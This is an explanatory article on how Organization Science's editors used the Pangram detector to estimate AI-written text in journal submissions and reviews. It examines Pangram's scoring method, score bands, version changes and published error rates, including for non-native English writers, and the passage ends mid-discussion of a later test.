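# How Organization Science used the Pangram detector to measure AI-written text in its submissions and reviews

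## The study, its material and its claims

*Organization Science* is an academic journal about organizations and management. It is one of 24 journals on the University of Texas at Dallas list, and many business schools count publications in these journals when they decide on tenure and promotion. In April 2026, four of the journal's editors published *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of how artificial intelligence was affecting the papers and reviews they receive. They scored the text of 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews with Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text a language model wrote.

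The editors reported that submissions had risen 42% since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The writing also became harder to read. Submissions from January 2026 scored 1.28 standard deviations lower than those from January 2021 on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. The editors attributed nearly all of both changes to heavily AI-generated submissions. They also found some degree of AI use in over 30% of recent reviews, and judged the AI-written reviews to be harder to read and to cover a narrower range of topics.

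The four are Lamar Pierce, the editor-in-chief; Sharique Hasan, a deputy editor who chaired the journal's AI Task Force; and Claudine Gartenberg and Alex Murray, both senior editors. Murray traced the idea for the study to a meeting of journal editors in Hong Kong. According to the University of Oregon's *The AI Deluge Upending Academia*, the editors there struggled to describe a new wave of "weightless, hard-to-parse manuscripts". Pierce said in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* that editors elsewhere shared the impression but nobody had hard evidence, so the study began as a test of what the four already suspected.

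### How a paper moves through the journal

An author uploads a paper to ScholarOne, the journal's online manuscript system, with an abstract of at most 250 words. A managing editor checks it for plagiarism and other obvious reasons to stop it. A deputy editor, who is a generalist within a subfield, then decides whether the paper should go forward and which senior editor should handle it. The senior editor, who knows the paper's subject better, decides afresh whether to send it to reviewers or turn it down. If the deputy editor or senior editor turns the paper down without sending it to reviewers, the decision is called a desk rejection.

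Papers that get past both editors go to at least two reviewers, who write reports and recommend a decision. Under Organization Science's *Submission Guidelines*, authors may nominate up to three reviewers, and the journal tries to use one of them. The senior editor weighs the reports and can accept the paper, reject it or invite the authors to revise and resubmit it (an R&R), normally within six months. Authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Editors do know who the authors are, so Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a desk rejection may reflect who wrote a paper as well as its content.

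The editors publish outcomes separately for four ranges of AI score. Those figures add up to 4,715 first submissions after ChatGPT's release, though the study does not print the totals given here. One or two editors decide on a desk rejection without seeing a reviewer's report, and 2,240 submissions (47.5%) were rejected this way. Editors sent the other 2,475 to reviewers and invited 485, about one in ten of all first submissions, to be revised and resubmitted.

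Volunteers do this work. To keep up with the volume, the journal raised the number of deputy editors from six to eleven and the number of active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

### The material

The submissions run from January 2021 to February 2026 and come from 11,887 authors. The study includes only first-round versions, which keeps out text that authors rewrote at the request of editors and reviewers. For most papers, Pangram scored only the abstract. The editors also scored the full text of 230 manuscripts to check whether abstracts represent the full papers well.

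The reviews come from 2,519 reviewers. The editors analyzed the full text of reviews entered directly into ScholarOne, which make up 79% of the total, but not those uploaded as PDFs. A complete analysis of papers and reviews would have required nearly 20,000 PDFs. ScholarOne does not allow automated downloads of these files, and processing them would have cost another $10,000. Reviewers who upload PDFs may use AI differently from those who enter text directly, but the editors could not test this with the reviews they analyzed.

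The online appendix to *More Versus Better* lists AI scores for 6,737 submissions, 220 fewer than the main text, and the editors do not explain the gap. Of the scored submissions, 2,022 date from before ChatGPT. The number of reviews Pangram scored is also uncertain. The editors chart submission volume and readability, which can be measured without a detector, over a longer period starting in 2013, and the appendix gives readability figures for 13,607 first submissions.

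Most research on AI in scientific writing has to use publicly available papers, which are a poor guide to what authors submit. According to *Demystifying Organization Science*, the journal rejects more than 90% of submissions. The papers it publishes have also been revised, so their text mixes the authors' work with that of editors and reviewers. Gartenberg and colleagues found that the vast majority of the journal's published abstracts scored below 15% on Pangram, while by February 2026 most submitted abstracts scored above that. Someone who read only the published issues would have concluded that little had changed. Publication delay explains some of the gap, since a paper printed in 2025 may have been submitted before ChatGPT existed.

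Rejected papers are also hard to find afterwards. The editors searched preprint servers, conference proceedings and other journals for papers they had rejected, and could not find the vast majority. Preprints avoid the selection problem, and the editors cite Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that authors who adopt AI upload 36% more preprints than those who do not. But preprint servers have no referee reports or decisions. A journal has both for each manuscript, so the editors could study how people responded to AI text as well as how much of it there was. They add that submitting means months of waiting, so a submission is some evidence of how good its authors think the paper is.

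The study is limited by its reliance on one journal's confidential files. The editors publish only aggregates, so repeating the analysis requires another journal's cooperation. They consider the pattern "surely pervasive across the sciences", based mainly on conversations with other editors. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, gives some reason for caution. He put AI writing at between 25% and 50% of economics working papers by summer 2026, yet wrote that the submission data he had obtained from economics and finance "tell a less dramatic story", so heavy use of AI need not bring a flood of submissions everywhere.

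### Concepts the analysis relies on

Pangram is a machine-learning model trained on human and AI-generated writing to tell them apart. In this study, it gives each text an AI score between 0 and 1. The score indicates how pervasive AI writing is in the text, but a score of 0.4 on an abstract does not mean that a model wrote 40% of the words. The editors sort abstracts into four bands. They assume little or no AI writing below 0.15, and they interpret scores from 0.15 to 0.30 as collaboration in which the researcher does most of the creative work. They take scores from 0.30 to 0.70 to mean that the author has handed substantial control to the AI, and they treat text scoring above 0.70 as primarily AI-generated. They describe these cut-offs as judgment calls and report that other groupings give similar findings.

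Detectors make two kinds of error. A false positive is a human text that the detector flags as AI, such as an abstract that a careful but formulaic writer wrote without AI. A false negative is an AI text that the detector classifies as human, such as a ChatGPT draft reworded enough to hide its origin. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. In the follow-up essay *More Versus Better, Part III*, Organization Science's editors suggest that their field should choose among detectors by the balance of these errors it can accept.

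The editors use a placebo period, January 2021 to November 2022, to measure how often Pangram raises false alarms on their own material. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so a score of 0.5 for an abstract from March 2021 is almost certainly a mistake. This is a good check because it uses the journal's own authors and their style of prose, but a period without AI texts cannot show how many AI texts the detector misses. WashU's description of these years as a control group is a little generous, because a true control group would consist of authors who wrote in 2024 or 2025 without access to a chatbot. The study has no such group, so other changes after 2022 remain possible explanations for the trends.

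The writing measures come in different units, so the editors convert them to standard deviations (SD), which describe how much texts typically vary. If readability followed a bell curve, an abstract 1.28 SD below average would be harder to read than about 90% of abstracts.

Fixed effects address the problem that authors who use AI may differ from those who do not in ways that also affect their papers' chances. A regression with author fixed effects compares papers by the same person. If someone submits one abstract scoring 0.05 and another scoring 0.80, the regression tests whether the second fared worse, so the author's general ability does not affect the comparison. Manuscript fixed effects similarly allow a comparison between an AI-written and a human-written review of the same paper.

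### The five claims

None of the study's five claims is wholly independent of Pangram, but some of the facts beneath them are.

Gartenberg and colleagues argue that AI use is the primary reason for the rise in submissions, ahead of growth in the field or in the journal's reputation. They measthe rise by counting files in ScholarOne, which doesn't depend on Pangram. They attribute it to AI because submissions in the lowest band of Pangram scores declined after ChatGPT's release, while submissions in every other band grew.

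The claim about writing also depends only partly on the detector. Flesch Reading Ease is calculated from counts of words, sentences and syllables, so detector errors cannot have produced the fall in readability. But to attribute the fall to AI, the editors need the detector's AI score, which has a correlation of −0.4 with readability across submissions. Even a more accurate detector would not help show whether a readability formula measures good academic writing.

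The editors' third claim is that the authors most likely to use AI, teams from countries where English is not the native language and newcomers to the field, get no benefit from it in review and may be hurt. The data list authors' institutions but not their native languages, so a team counts as non-native-English if all its authors work outside a handful of countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. About 35% of first submissions come from such teams. The group would include a Briton writing alone at a Dutch university, and the editors call the measure noisy. The journal's records alone show how often these teams are rejected. The editors also use the Pangram scores to test whether AI text changes the teams' chances.

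There is much less evidence about newcomers. In the appendix, a one-standard-deviation increase in a team's number of earlier submissions to the journal is associated with an AI score only 0.003 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the published tables tests whether AI text helps or harms newcomers' chances, so that half of the claim goes beyond the published evidence.

Of the study's claims, the one about reviews depends most on the detector. The editors count words from five topics (theory, contribution, clarity, data and empirics) and find that AI-written reviews lean toward theory, away from data, and cover a narrower range. They need no detector to count the words, but they rely on Pangram alone to sort the reviews into the AI and human groups they compare.

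Finally, the editors argue that career incentives drive the surge. Schools do not announce what they pay or promote for, so the editors infer it from behavior. They identify schools whose output in the Texas list's journals rose by more than the median after the list appeared in 2005, and match 48 of these "responders" to 48 other schools with similar earlier records. After ChatGPT, monthly submissions from a responder school rose by 0.101 more than those from its counterparts, or about 1.2 extra papers per school per year (a derived figure). The difference falls to 0.067, significant only at the 10% level, when the editors leave out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. This comparison does not rely on Pangram's scores, but the editors use them to locate the increase, which is in the bands above 15%, with essentially none in the lowest. They describe their measure of incentives as noisy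 and ask for more rigorous work on it.

### Disclosures

Pangram gave the editors research credits and technical support. Duke's Fuqua School of Business and the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School provided funding. Free credits are a modest inducement, but Pangram has a commercial interest in a study that treats its scores as reliable, and most of the study's conclusions depend on that reliability. Under the data agreement, Pangram deleted the texts after scoring them and did not use them for training. Duke's ethics board ruled that the project was not human subjects research, and the publisher's lawyers confirmed that it complied with the journal's privacy policy.

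The text appeared as an editorial, as Pierce announced in *Organization Science Editorial on AI in the Review Process*. The journal's rules bar him from submitting anything other than editorials while he is editor-in-chief. The article lists 2 April 2026 as its date of receipt, revision and acceptance, which leaves no time for the ordinary process between submission and acceptance. The editors do thank eight people for comments, and they mention that nearly all the reviews they received while preparing the article questioned whether they were really measuring writing quality.

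The editors handle the workload that the study describes, and editorial decisions at their own journal are part of its evidence. Pierce called the four of them "avid users" of AI and said that they were making no normative judgment on its use. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help write the code for the statistical analysis and the scripts that merged the data, computed the readability measures and sent texts to Pangram. They say that they reviewed all of it. They also used Claude to outline the discussion section and smooth awkward phrasing, and Grammarly for light copyediting. Pangram gave the finished editorial a score of 8.8%, well inside the lowest band, and the editors attribute much of that to an AI-written passage defining the readability measures.

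## How Pangram turns a text into a score

Pangram's AI score estimates how much a language model changed a person's original text. The editors used version 3.1, which Pangram Labs released in January 2026. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that all version 3 releases use. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Pangram. The paper gives the training data and cut-offs for a research version. The commercial detector uses the same method, but its exact numbers may differ. Its model card, a short technical description titled *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), lists scientific papers as an additional kind of training text.

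Older detectors sort texts into human and AI, which works for a student essay copied straight from ChatGPT but works poorly for edited text. If a person and a chatbot write separate paragraphs, each word has a clear author. But if the chatbot rephrases the person's paragraph, its wording expresses the person's ideas, and nobody can sensibly assign each word to one or the other. EditLens therefore estimates the amount of change in the text as a whole.

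When Thai and colleagues ran Pangram's earlier detector on texts that AI had polished to different degrees, nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. EditLens scores rose gradually with the amount of polish. If the editors had used the earlier detector, their two middle bands would have been almost empty.

### Making the training examples

Thai and colleagues started with Amazon and Google reviews, Reddit stories, news articles and educational web pages that people wrote before large language models came into wide use in 2022. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit these texts and write a fully AI-generated counterpart to each. The training set held 60,000 texts of 75 to 799 words, of which 18,810 were human-written, 22,381 AI-edited and 18,809 fully AI-generated.

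The edits came from 303 instructions, such as "Make this more descriptive". The researchers trained on 242 of them and kept the rest for tuning and testing, so that the detector could not succeed by memorizing particular requests. Some resemble what an author might ask for before submitting to a journal, such as a more scholarly tone or prose that reads as if a native speaker wrote it. But the list is weighted towards substantial changes, with 84 instructions about tone and style and 59 about adding detail, compared with six about grammar. Chatbots wrote all but 29 of the instructions, so the mix may not match what people ask for.

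### From distance to score

Because the researchers had both versions of each edited text, they could measure how much the AI had changed. They write the original as x, the edited text as y and the amount of change as Δ:

Δ(x, y) = 1 − sim(x, y)

Here sim is a measure of similarity. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, so the change is 0.

They tried two measures, cosine distance and soft n-grams. For cosine distance, a separate model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and cosine distance is 1 minus that similarity. For each phrase of a certain length in the edited text, the soft n-grams method looks for a phrase with nearly the same meaning in the original. The similarity is the share of phrases with a match. Swapping in a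 synonym therefore has little effect on the similarity, and cutting a sentence has none, because all the remaining phrases still have a match.

Raw cosine distances are small numbers, so the researchers stretched them. They looked through examples and decided that a distance of up to 0.03, the size of an added comma or a corrected typo, should still count as human. A distance of 0.15 best separated the heaviest edits from texts that AI had written outright. They set everything below 0.03 to 0 and everything above 0.15 to 1, and in between they used:

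scaled change = (distance − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

A scaled change of 0.30 is thus a cosine distance of about 0.066 (a derived figure).

To test whether these distances match what people notice, Thai and colleagues showed three experienced readers 100 human texts, each with two AI-edited versions, and asked which version had more AI editing. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.67 when cosine distance was treated as a fourth reader and 0.66 when soft n-grams were. With ties counted, the values fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. They call this moderate agreement, which seems fair. The distances follow readers' impressions but would often rank two similar edits differently than readers would.

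The detector itself never gets the original. An editor at a journal has only the submitted abstract, so the researchers trained a language model to predict the distance from the edited text alone. It learns which kinds of wording tend to go with large changes. The best possible prediction is an average:

f*(y) = E[Δ(X, y) | Y = y]

This prediction is the average amount of change from the original X to the text y, with each possible original weighted by its probability given y. The same polished sentence might have started as a nearly identical draft or as a one-line prompt.

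The researchers got better results when the model did not predict this number directly. Their best version sorts texts into four classes of increasing change and gives a probability for each. The score is then the average of the classes' midpoints, weighted by those probabilities:

score = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + p₃m₃ + p₄m₄

On a scale from 0 to 1, the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The published formula must be slightly incomplete, because it would never give a score below 0.125, yet the paper's cut-off between human and AI-edited text is 0.039. Pangram must also stretch the scores towards the ends of the scale. Pangram 3.1 also outputs a value for each of several levels of AI involvement, though its model card does not give the number of levels. Pangram describes these as buckets that it collapses into one score.

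Collapsing the classes into a single score loses information. Suppose the detector gives a probability of 1 to the second class, which means fairly light editing. The score is 0.375. The score is also 0.375 if the detector gives a probability of two-thirds to the lowest class and one-third to the highest, because the abstract is either untouched or entirely AI-written. A better detector would have fewer such doubtful cases, but whenever the text leaves real doubt, the score will combine how much AI was used with how likely it is that AI was used at all.

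### One paragraph at three levels of editing

In its technical introduction to version 3.0, Pangram took a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, asked ChatGPT to edit it in three ways, and scored each result. The table adds two derived items for each result, the cosine distance its score would imply under the research version's cut-offs and the band in which the editors would have put it.

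| Instruction to ChatGPT | AI score | Implied distance | Pangram's label | Editors' band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up for submission to a literary journal | 0.52 | 0.092 | Lightly edited | 30–70% |
| Make the language more vibrant | 0.79 | 0.125 | Moderately edited | Above 70% |
| Rewrite in the style of Ishiguro | 0.89 | 0.137 | Fully AI | Above 70% |

Even the clean-up, which Pangram counts as a light edit, scored above 0.5. Simple corrections score much lower. Thai and colleagues applied nine of the standard edits in Grammarly, a writing assistant, to about 200 human texts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while summarizing and adding detail produced the highest. This is a problem for a study of abstracts, because a researcher who writes a whole paper by hand and asks a chatbot to condense it into a 200-word abstract could get a high score on the only part that Pangram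 scores.

The score is therefore not the percentage of words that AI wrote. A chatbot could replace every word in an abstract with a synonym and barely change the meaning, and hence the cosine distance. *MixDetect* (2026) measures AI editing by multiplying its scope (how much of the text the AI touched) by its intensity (how heavily it changed those parts). Light edits to every sentence (1.0 × 0.3) and a complete rewrite of three sentences in ten (0.3 × 1.0) both score 0.30. This measure correlates with EditLens scores at above 0.9, so the EditLens score probably doesn't distinguish between the two cases either.

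The score also depends on how people edit a text after an AI writes it. When experts edited AI-written drafts, EditLens scores fell in 88.9% of cases, by 0.33 on average, though the size of the drop varied widely. An author who thoroughly reworks a chatbot's draft may therefore end up in the same band as one who writes the draft and has a chatbot polish it. The journal editors' data can't distinguish between these two authors.

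### Windows, short texts and the bias against false alarms

Pangram 3.1 needs at least 75 words and can process up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. It divides longer documents into windows. According to Emi and colleagues, it first scores overlapping windows of a fixed size. Where the result is uncertain, or where neighboring windows get different labels, it tries smaller windows to find the boundary between human and AI text. It then groups consecutive sentences with similar scores and returns windows that do not overlap.

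Gartenberg and colleagues say Pangram's window is usually about 400 words. An abstract of at most 250 words normally fits in one window and gets one score, which has the ambiguity described above. The score is also ambiguous because Pangram cannot separate human and AI passages much shorter than 75 words. If an author and a chatbot write alternating sentences of a 150-word abstract, Pangram will probably treat the whole abstract as AI-assisted.

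For a full manuscript, which has many windows, the editors average the window scores, weighted by word count, and treat the result as an approximation to the proportion of the text with AI characteristics. This works well if most windows score near 0 or 1. For example, if five of a manuscript's 25 equal windows score 0.95 and the other twenty score 0.02, the average is 0.21, and about a fifth of the text is AI-written. But a manuscript that a chatbot polished lightly throughout, with every window at 0.21, has the same average. A score of 0.21 therefore means something different for a manuscript than for an abstract, and two manuscripts with that score may contain very different amounts of AI-written text.

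Pangram's software also reports what fractions of a document it classifies as human, AI-assisted and AI-generated, and Spero (2026), in *Pangram 3.0 API Migration Guide*, advises users to use these fractions instead of averaged scores. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) similarly calculates the percentage of windows in each book that Pangram does not label as human. The result is a real proportion, although of windows rather than words. The choice hardly matters for abstracts, because an abstract is a single window and each fraction can only be 0 or 1. For the 230 full manuscripts, the fractions would have been easier to interpret than averaged scores.

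Pangram also designs its detector to avoid flagging human text as AI. Training penalizes the model more for this error than for missing AI text, and a later adjustment pushes its outputs further towards human. Emi and colleagues say that this makes a false positive five times less likely than a false negative. Doubtful texts therefore get lower scores than they would if the average in the formula above were neutral, and the detector misses more AI text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), a later version, 3.3.2, flagged just one of 5,000 human abstracts but classified 26.5% of AI-rewritten social science abstracts as fully human. A journal that uses Pangram to measure how much AI text it receives is therefore more likely to underestimate the amount than overestimate it, as Gartenberg and colleagues say of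 their figures for 2026.

### The editors' bands and Pangram's labels

Along with the score, Pangram 3.1 gives each window one of four labels. "Human-written" covers text with no AI help or extremely minor help. "Lightly AI-assisted" covers text with surface changes, such as corrected grammar, smoother phrasing or translation. "Moderately AI-assisted" covers text in which the AI may have rewritten large portions, changed the structure or added content. "Fully AI-generated" also covers text that a person drafted and an AI then rewrote so heavily that the AI became the main author.

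The editors used their own score bands instead of these labels, and the model card for version 3.1 doesn't give the score range for each label. In *Pangram 3.3*, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report the cut-offs Pangram published for a later version. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) gives another set of cut-offs, for a small EditLens model that Pangram released to researchers.

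| Scheme | Human | Some AI | More AI | Mostly or fully AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization Science's editors (version 3.1) | Below 0.15 | 0.15–0.30 | 0.30–0.70 | Above 0.70 |
| Pangram's labels (version 3.3) | Up to 0.25 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.50–0.75 | 0.75 and above |
| Small open EditLens model | Below 0.16 | 0.16–0.63 (one category) | (same category) | Above 0.63 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because Pangram changed its scoring scale in version 3.3 and the open model uses its own. Still, the editors' outer cutoffs look reasonable beside the others, since almost any scheme would treat a score of 0.05 as human and one of 0.95 as AI.

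The line at 0.30, where the editors say control shifts from researcher to AI, is harder to defend. In Pangram's example, asking an AI to clean up a paragraph for a journal was enough to push the paragraph's score past that line. In a test with 412 texts, Thai and colleagues found that a single AI edit raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average, enough to move a text from near zero past 0.30. Version 3.1 may be somewhat more lenient than the earlier versions that produced these results, since Pangram made it less likely to apply the "lightly AI-assisted" label. But many abstracts in the 30–70% band may still come from authors who wrote their own text and had a chatbot improve the English.

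Translation is a problem for a journal with many authors outside English-speaking countries. Pangram's definitions count it as light assistance. Yet after the company scored the peer reviews for a large machine-learning conference in 2025, one reviewer who reported writing in Chinese and translating with GPT said that Pangram had rated only one of five reviews as lightly edited and the other four as moderately or heavily edited. Another reviewer, who had used AI only to smooth the writing, said that all of their reviews were marked as human. These are anecdotes from people who chose to post about their results, but they show that the labels can differ widely from the intention behind an edit.

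The editors' descriptions of the bands refer to creative effort and control, which no detector can observe from a text's wording. When it launched version 3.0, Pangram (2025) called drawing lines between its categories "more of an art than a science" and acknowledged that its software cannot tell where an idea came from. If a researcher took a theory from a chatbot and wrote it up by hand, the manuscript would fall in the lowest band.

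The editors report that other cut-offs produce similar findings. This is believable for the broad trends, because a general rise in scores would show up wherever they drew the lines. Much of their statistical work also uses the continuous score rather than the bands. But similar findings under other cut-offs do not show that the text in each band was produced the way the band's description suggests, so it is safer to read the bands as low, moderate, high and very high scores.

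### Which version, and whether anyone can run it again

Pangram changes often, so anyone repeating the study needs to know which version produced the scores. Version 3.0 came out on 11 December 2025 and introduced the four labels. Version 3.1, which the editors used, followed on 16 January 2026. Pangram automatically moved everyone using its API from 3.0 to 3.1.

Pangram released version 3.2 on 27 February 2026, and Thai (2026), in *Introducing Pangram 3.2*, reports that it caught somewhat more AI text. Version 3.3, released in May, caught somewhat more text from newer language models and produced fewer false positives on non-native English. It also rescaled the score, so a 0.30 from May 2026 is not equivalent to a 0.30 from January. Two small updates followed within a week, one of which changed how Pangram divides documents of over 450 words. That change would affect manuscripts but not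 abstracts.

Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) introduced Pangram 4 in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* at the end of July, and researchers were using version 4.1 by November, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4*, which quotes the new model card, the score is now the probability that a passage is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A passage that is certainly AI-assisted therefore scores 0.5, however light or heavy the assistance. This would change the meaning of the editors' 15–30% band, which they read as collaboration led by the researcher. Any score in that range would leave at least a 40% probability that the text is human (calculated here from the formula), so the band would contain passages that the detector was unsure about.

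Pangram planned to keep version 3 available only until 30 September 2026, according to The Decoder. Another journal running the same analysis now would have to use Pangram 4 and choose new cut-offs, or use the open EditLens models, which Pangram allows for non-commercial research. The open models are smaller than the commercial detector and less accurate on AI-edited text, but they will not change between analyses. Either way, the journal would need to repeat the placebo test on its own pre-ChatGPT papers, since the editors' results apply only to version 3.1.

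## How accurate the score is on texts like these

Gartenberg and colleagues justify trusting Pangram mainly by citing an independent test by two University of Chicago economists and Pangram's own figure of 99.84% accuracy on human-written text. Both suggest that Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. But the editors also need to know how many AI-written abstracts Pangram misses and whether a score of 0.2 or 0.5 on an abstract means what they take it to mean, and they have much less evidence on these questions.

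### The independent test

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared Pangram with two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and with an older free detector. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres. For each passage, they had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write one of similar length on the same topic. They counted how many human passages each detector flagged and how many AI passages it missed.

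Both error rates depend on the cut-off, the score at which a text starts to count as AI, so the researchers tried five cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.9. At 0.1, Pangram flagged 0.10% of the human passages, which works out to two of the 1,992. At 0.5 and above it flagged none. It missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of the AI passages, depending on the model and the cut-off. The editors quote these rates. GPTZero missed a similar share of AI passages but flagged 0.7% of the human ones, and Originality.ai missed up to 42% of the passages from one model. The researchers also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages in any genre, while GPTZero missed more than half in most genres.

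The test is less reassuring for a journal because half of the human passages in it are excerpts from old novels and none are academic.

| Genre | Human passages | Average words | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed (worst model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 1,000 | 967 | 0% | 0% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0% |
| News | 300 | 460 | 0.08% | 0.33% |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0% | 1.0% |
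| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.75% | 2.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Blogs and restaurant reviews are closest in length to the journal's abstracts. Errors are still rare in these genres, but the table slightly understates every detector's error rates, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off for each genre using the same passages they then used to measure errors. For restaurant reviews, Pangram's best cut-off was 0.002. At the editors' lowest cut-off, 0.15, Pangram would have flagged no more human reviews than at 0.002 and would probably have missed more AI ones.

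The version of Pangram matters more, because Jabarian and Imas used the one available in May 2025, before Pangram scored degrees of AI editing. Its scores clustered near 0 and 1, so the error rates barely changed as the cut-off rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Two of the cut-offs they tested, 0.3 and 0.7, match the editors' own, but almost no texts scored between them. They also tested only texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. They describe a detector that can recognize different kinds of AI help as a future development.

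So the test shows that an older version of Pangram could tell a human's blog post from a chatbot's. It does not cover abstracts, chatbot-edited text, or the boundaries at 15%, 30% and 70%. When discussing reviews, the editors say that "our experiments" point to substantial AI use in the 30–70% band, but they do not describe these experiments in the article or its appendix, so nobody else can judge them.

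They argue that a newer version should do better than the one Jabarian and Imas tested, especially since most of the submissions date from when language models were weaker. This is reasonable for text that a chatbot wrote outright. They also say that Pangram updated version 3.1 after the latest AI releases, such as Claude Opus 4.6. The model card lists Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 among the models on which 3.1 improved, but not Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 can have affected very few of the submissions, since they end in February 2026.

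### Pangram's own error rates

The editors cite the model card for version 3.1 as their source for the 99.84%. The card has no such figure. It appears in the post with which Pangram launched version 3.0, in a table showing how that version labeled human-written essays:

| Label given to human-written essays | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully human-written | 99.84% |
| Lightly AI-assisted | 0.14% |
| Moderately AI-assisted | 0.013% |
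| Fully AI-generated | 0.0064% |

The figure therefore applies to essays, an earlier version of the detector, and Pangram's labels. Since 3.1 is the more lenient version, the mix-up probably makes little difference to the error rate. But someone repeating the study should not apply the number to abstracts.

The card does have figures for texts closer to the journal's. Emi and colleagues report these false positive rates for version 3.1:

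| Human-written texts | Number | False positive rate | Texts flagged (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing in English | 62,971 | 0.03% | About 19 |
| Biomedical research papers | 65,053 | 0.05% | About 33 |
| Academic writing, Google-translated | 600 | 0.17% | 1 |
| Poetry | 12,769 | 3.50% | About 447 |

These are the vendor's own measurements, and the card leaves out details needed to check them. "Academic writing" could mean student essays or journal articles. Some of Pangram's tests use unseen examples from the same collections as the training data, which are easier to classify than texts from unfamiliar sources, and the card does not identify these tests. The error rate can also vary widely with the kind of text, as the poetry figure shows, so a rate from one genre is only a rough guide to another.

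Pangram's definition of an error also doesn't match the editors' definition of AI use. Pangram reports how often human texts get the wrong label, but doesn't specify whether "lightly AI-assisted" counts as wrong. The editors use the score rather than the label. If version 3.1 labeled texts as human up to a score of about 0.25, as version 3.3 does, Pangram would count a score of 0.20 for a human-written abstract as correct, while the editors would count the abstract as collaborative AI use. This could explain why Pangram's reported error rates are a small fraction of 1%, while about 5% (a derived figure) of the journal's abstracts from before ChatGPT scored above 0.15.

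Independent tests agree that Pangram rarely labels human writing as AI-written. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human writing from before ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, the test used 495 human passages by 99 authors, divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing, and Pangram flagged none of them. An equal split gives about 165 scientific passages, and zero errors on that many is compatible with a true error rate of up to roughly 2% on scientific writing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* provides stronger evidence, with one false alarm on 5,000 human abstracts.

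### Writers who are not native English speakers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that the detectors of the time were biased against people writing in English as a second language. If Pangram mistook non-native English for AI-written text, that would undermine the Organization Science editors' conclusion that teams based outside English-speaking countries use AI more than others.

Emi and colleagues ran version 3.1 on the 2023 study's 91 texts by non-native English speakers and got no false positives. With so few texts, the true rate could still be about 3% (our calculation). They also caution against relying on public benchmarks like this one, because a company can easily train its detector on them.

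Gartenberg and colleagues, the journal's editors, report a more informative test in their online appendix. They compare teams from non-English-speaking countries with other teams, using the 2,022 scored abstracts from before ChatGPT. The average score was about 0.025, and teams from non-English-speaking countries scored 0.003 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, any bias against them in the average score was probably no larger than about 0.003 (a derived figure). The two groups were also about equally likely to score above 0.30 or above 0.70. After ChatGPT, the share of abstracts scoring at least 0.30 rose by 9.4 percentage points more among teams from non-English-speaking countries. The editors attribute this gap to AI use because there was no gap before ChatGPT.

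This is good evidence against the kind of bias found in 2023. Its main weakness is that the editors infer native language from where authors work, which mixes the two groups and would make a real bias look smaller. People who submit to a leading English-language journal are also likely to write better English than most non-native speakers, and some pay for professional editing. The test therefore supports using Pangram on this journal's authors, but not on, say, first-year students. Version 3.3 improved on non-native English, which implies that earlier versions still produced some false positives.

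Ordinary machine translation does not seem to raise Pangram scores, but ChatGPT might, because it tends to rephrase as it translates. Google Translate was available throughout the placebo period, and some authors presumably used it, yet teams from non-English-speaking countries did not score higher. The vendor also found one false positive in 600 translated texts. Suppose a Korean and a Canadian researcher each write their own abstract and ask a chatbot to fix the English. The Korean author's draft may need more changes, and it would then get a higher score for the same request. The score would correctly reflect AI's changes to the text, but the Korean author's abstract might score above 0.30 and the Canadian's below it. A test on abstracts from before ChatGPT cannot detect this problem.

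### How often Pangram misses AI text

Jabarian and Imas gave their models a topic and a word count. An author who wants an abstract is more likely to paste in a finished paper and ask for a summary, so the chatbot has the author's argument, terms and style to work from. That text could be much harder to detect.

Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) tested a similar situation in *SnapJudge*. They removed a paragraph or a mathematical proof from papers posted on the preprint server arXiv before ChatGPT, then gave a language model the rest of the paper and asked it to write the missing passage in the style of the original. They then ran 500 pairs of human and AI paragraphs through Pangram, using AI passages from five leading models.

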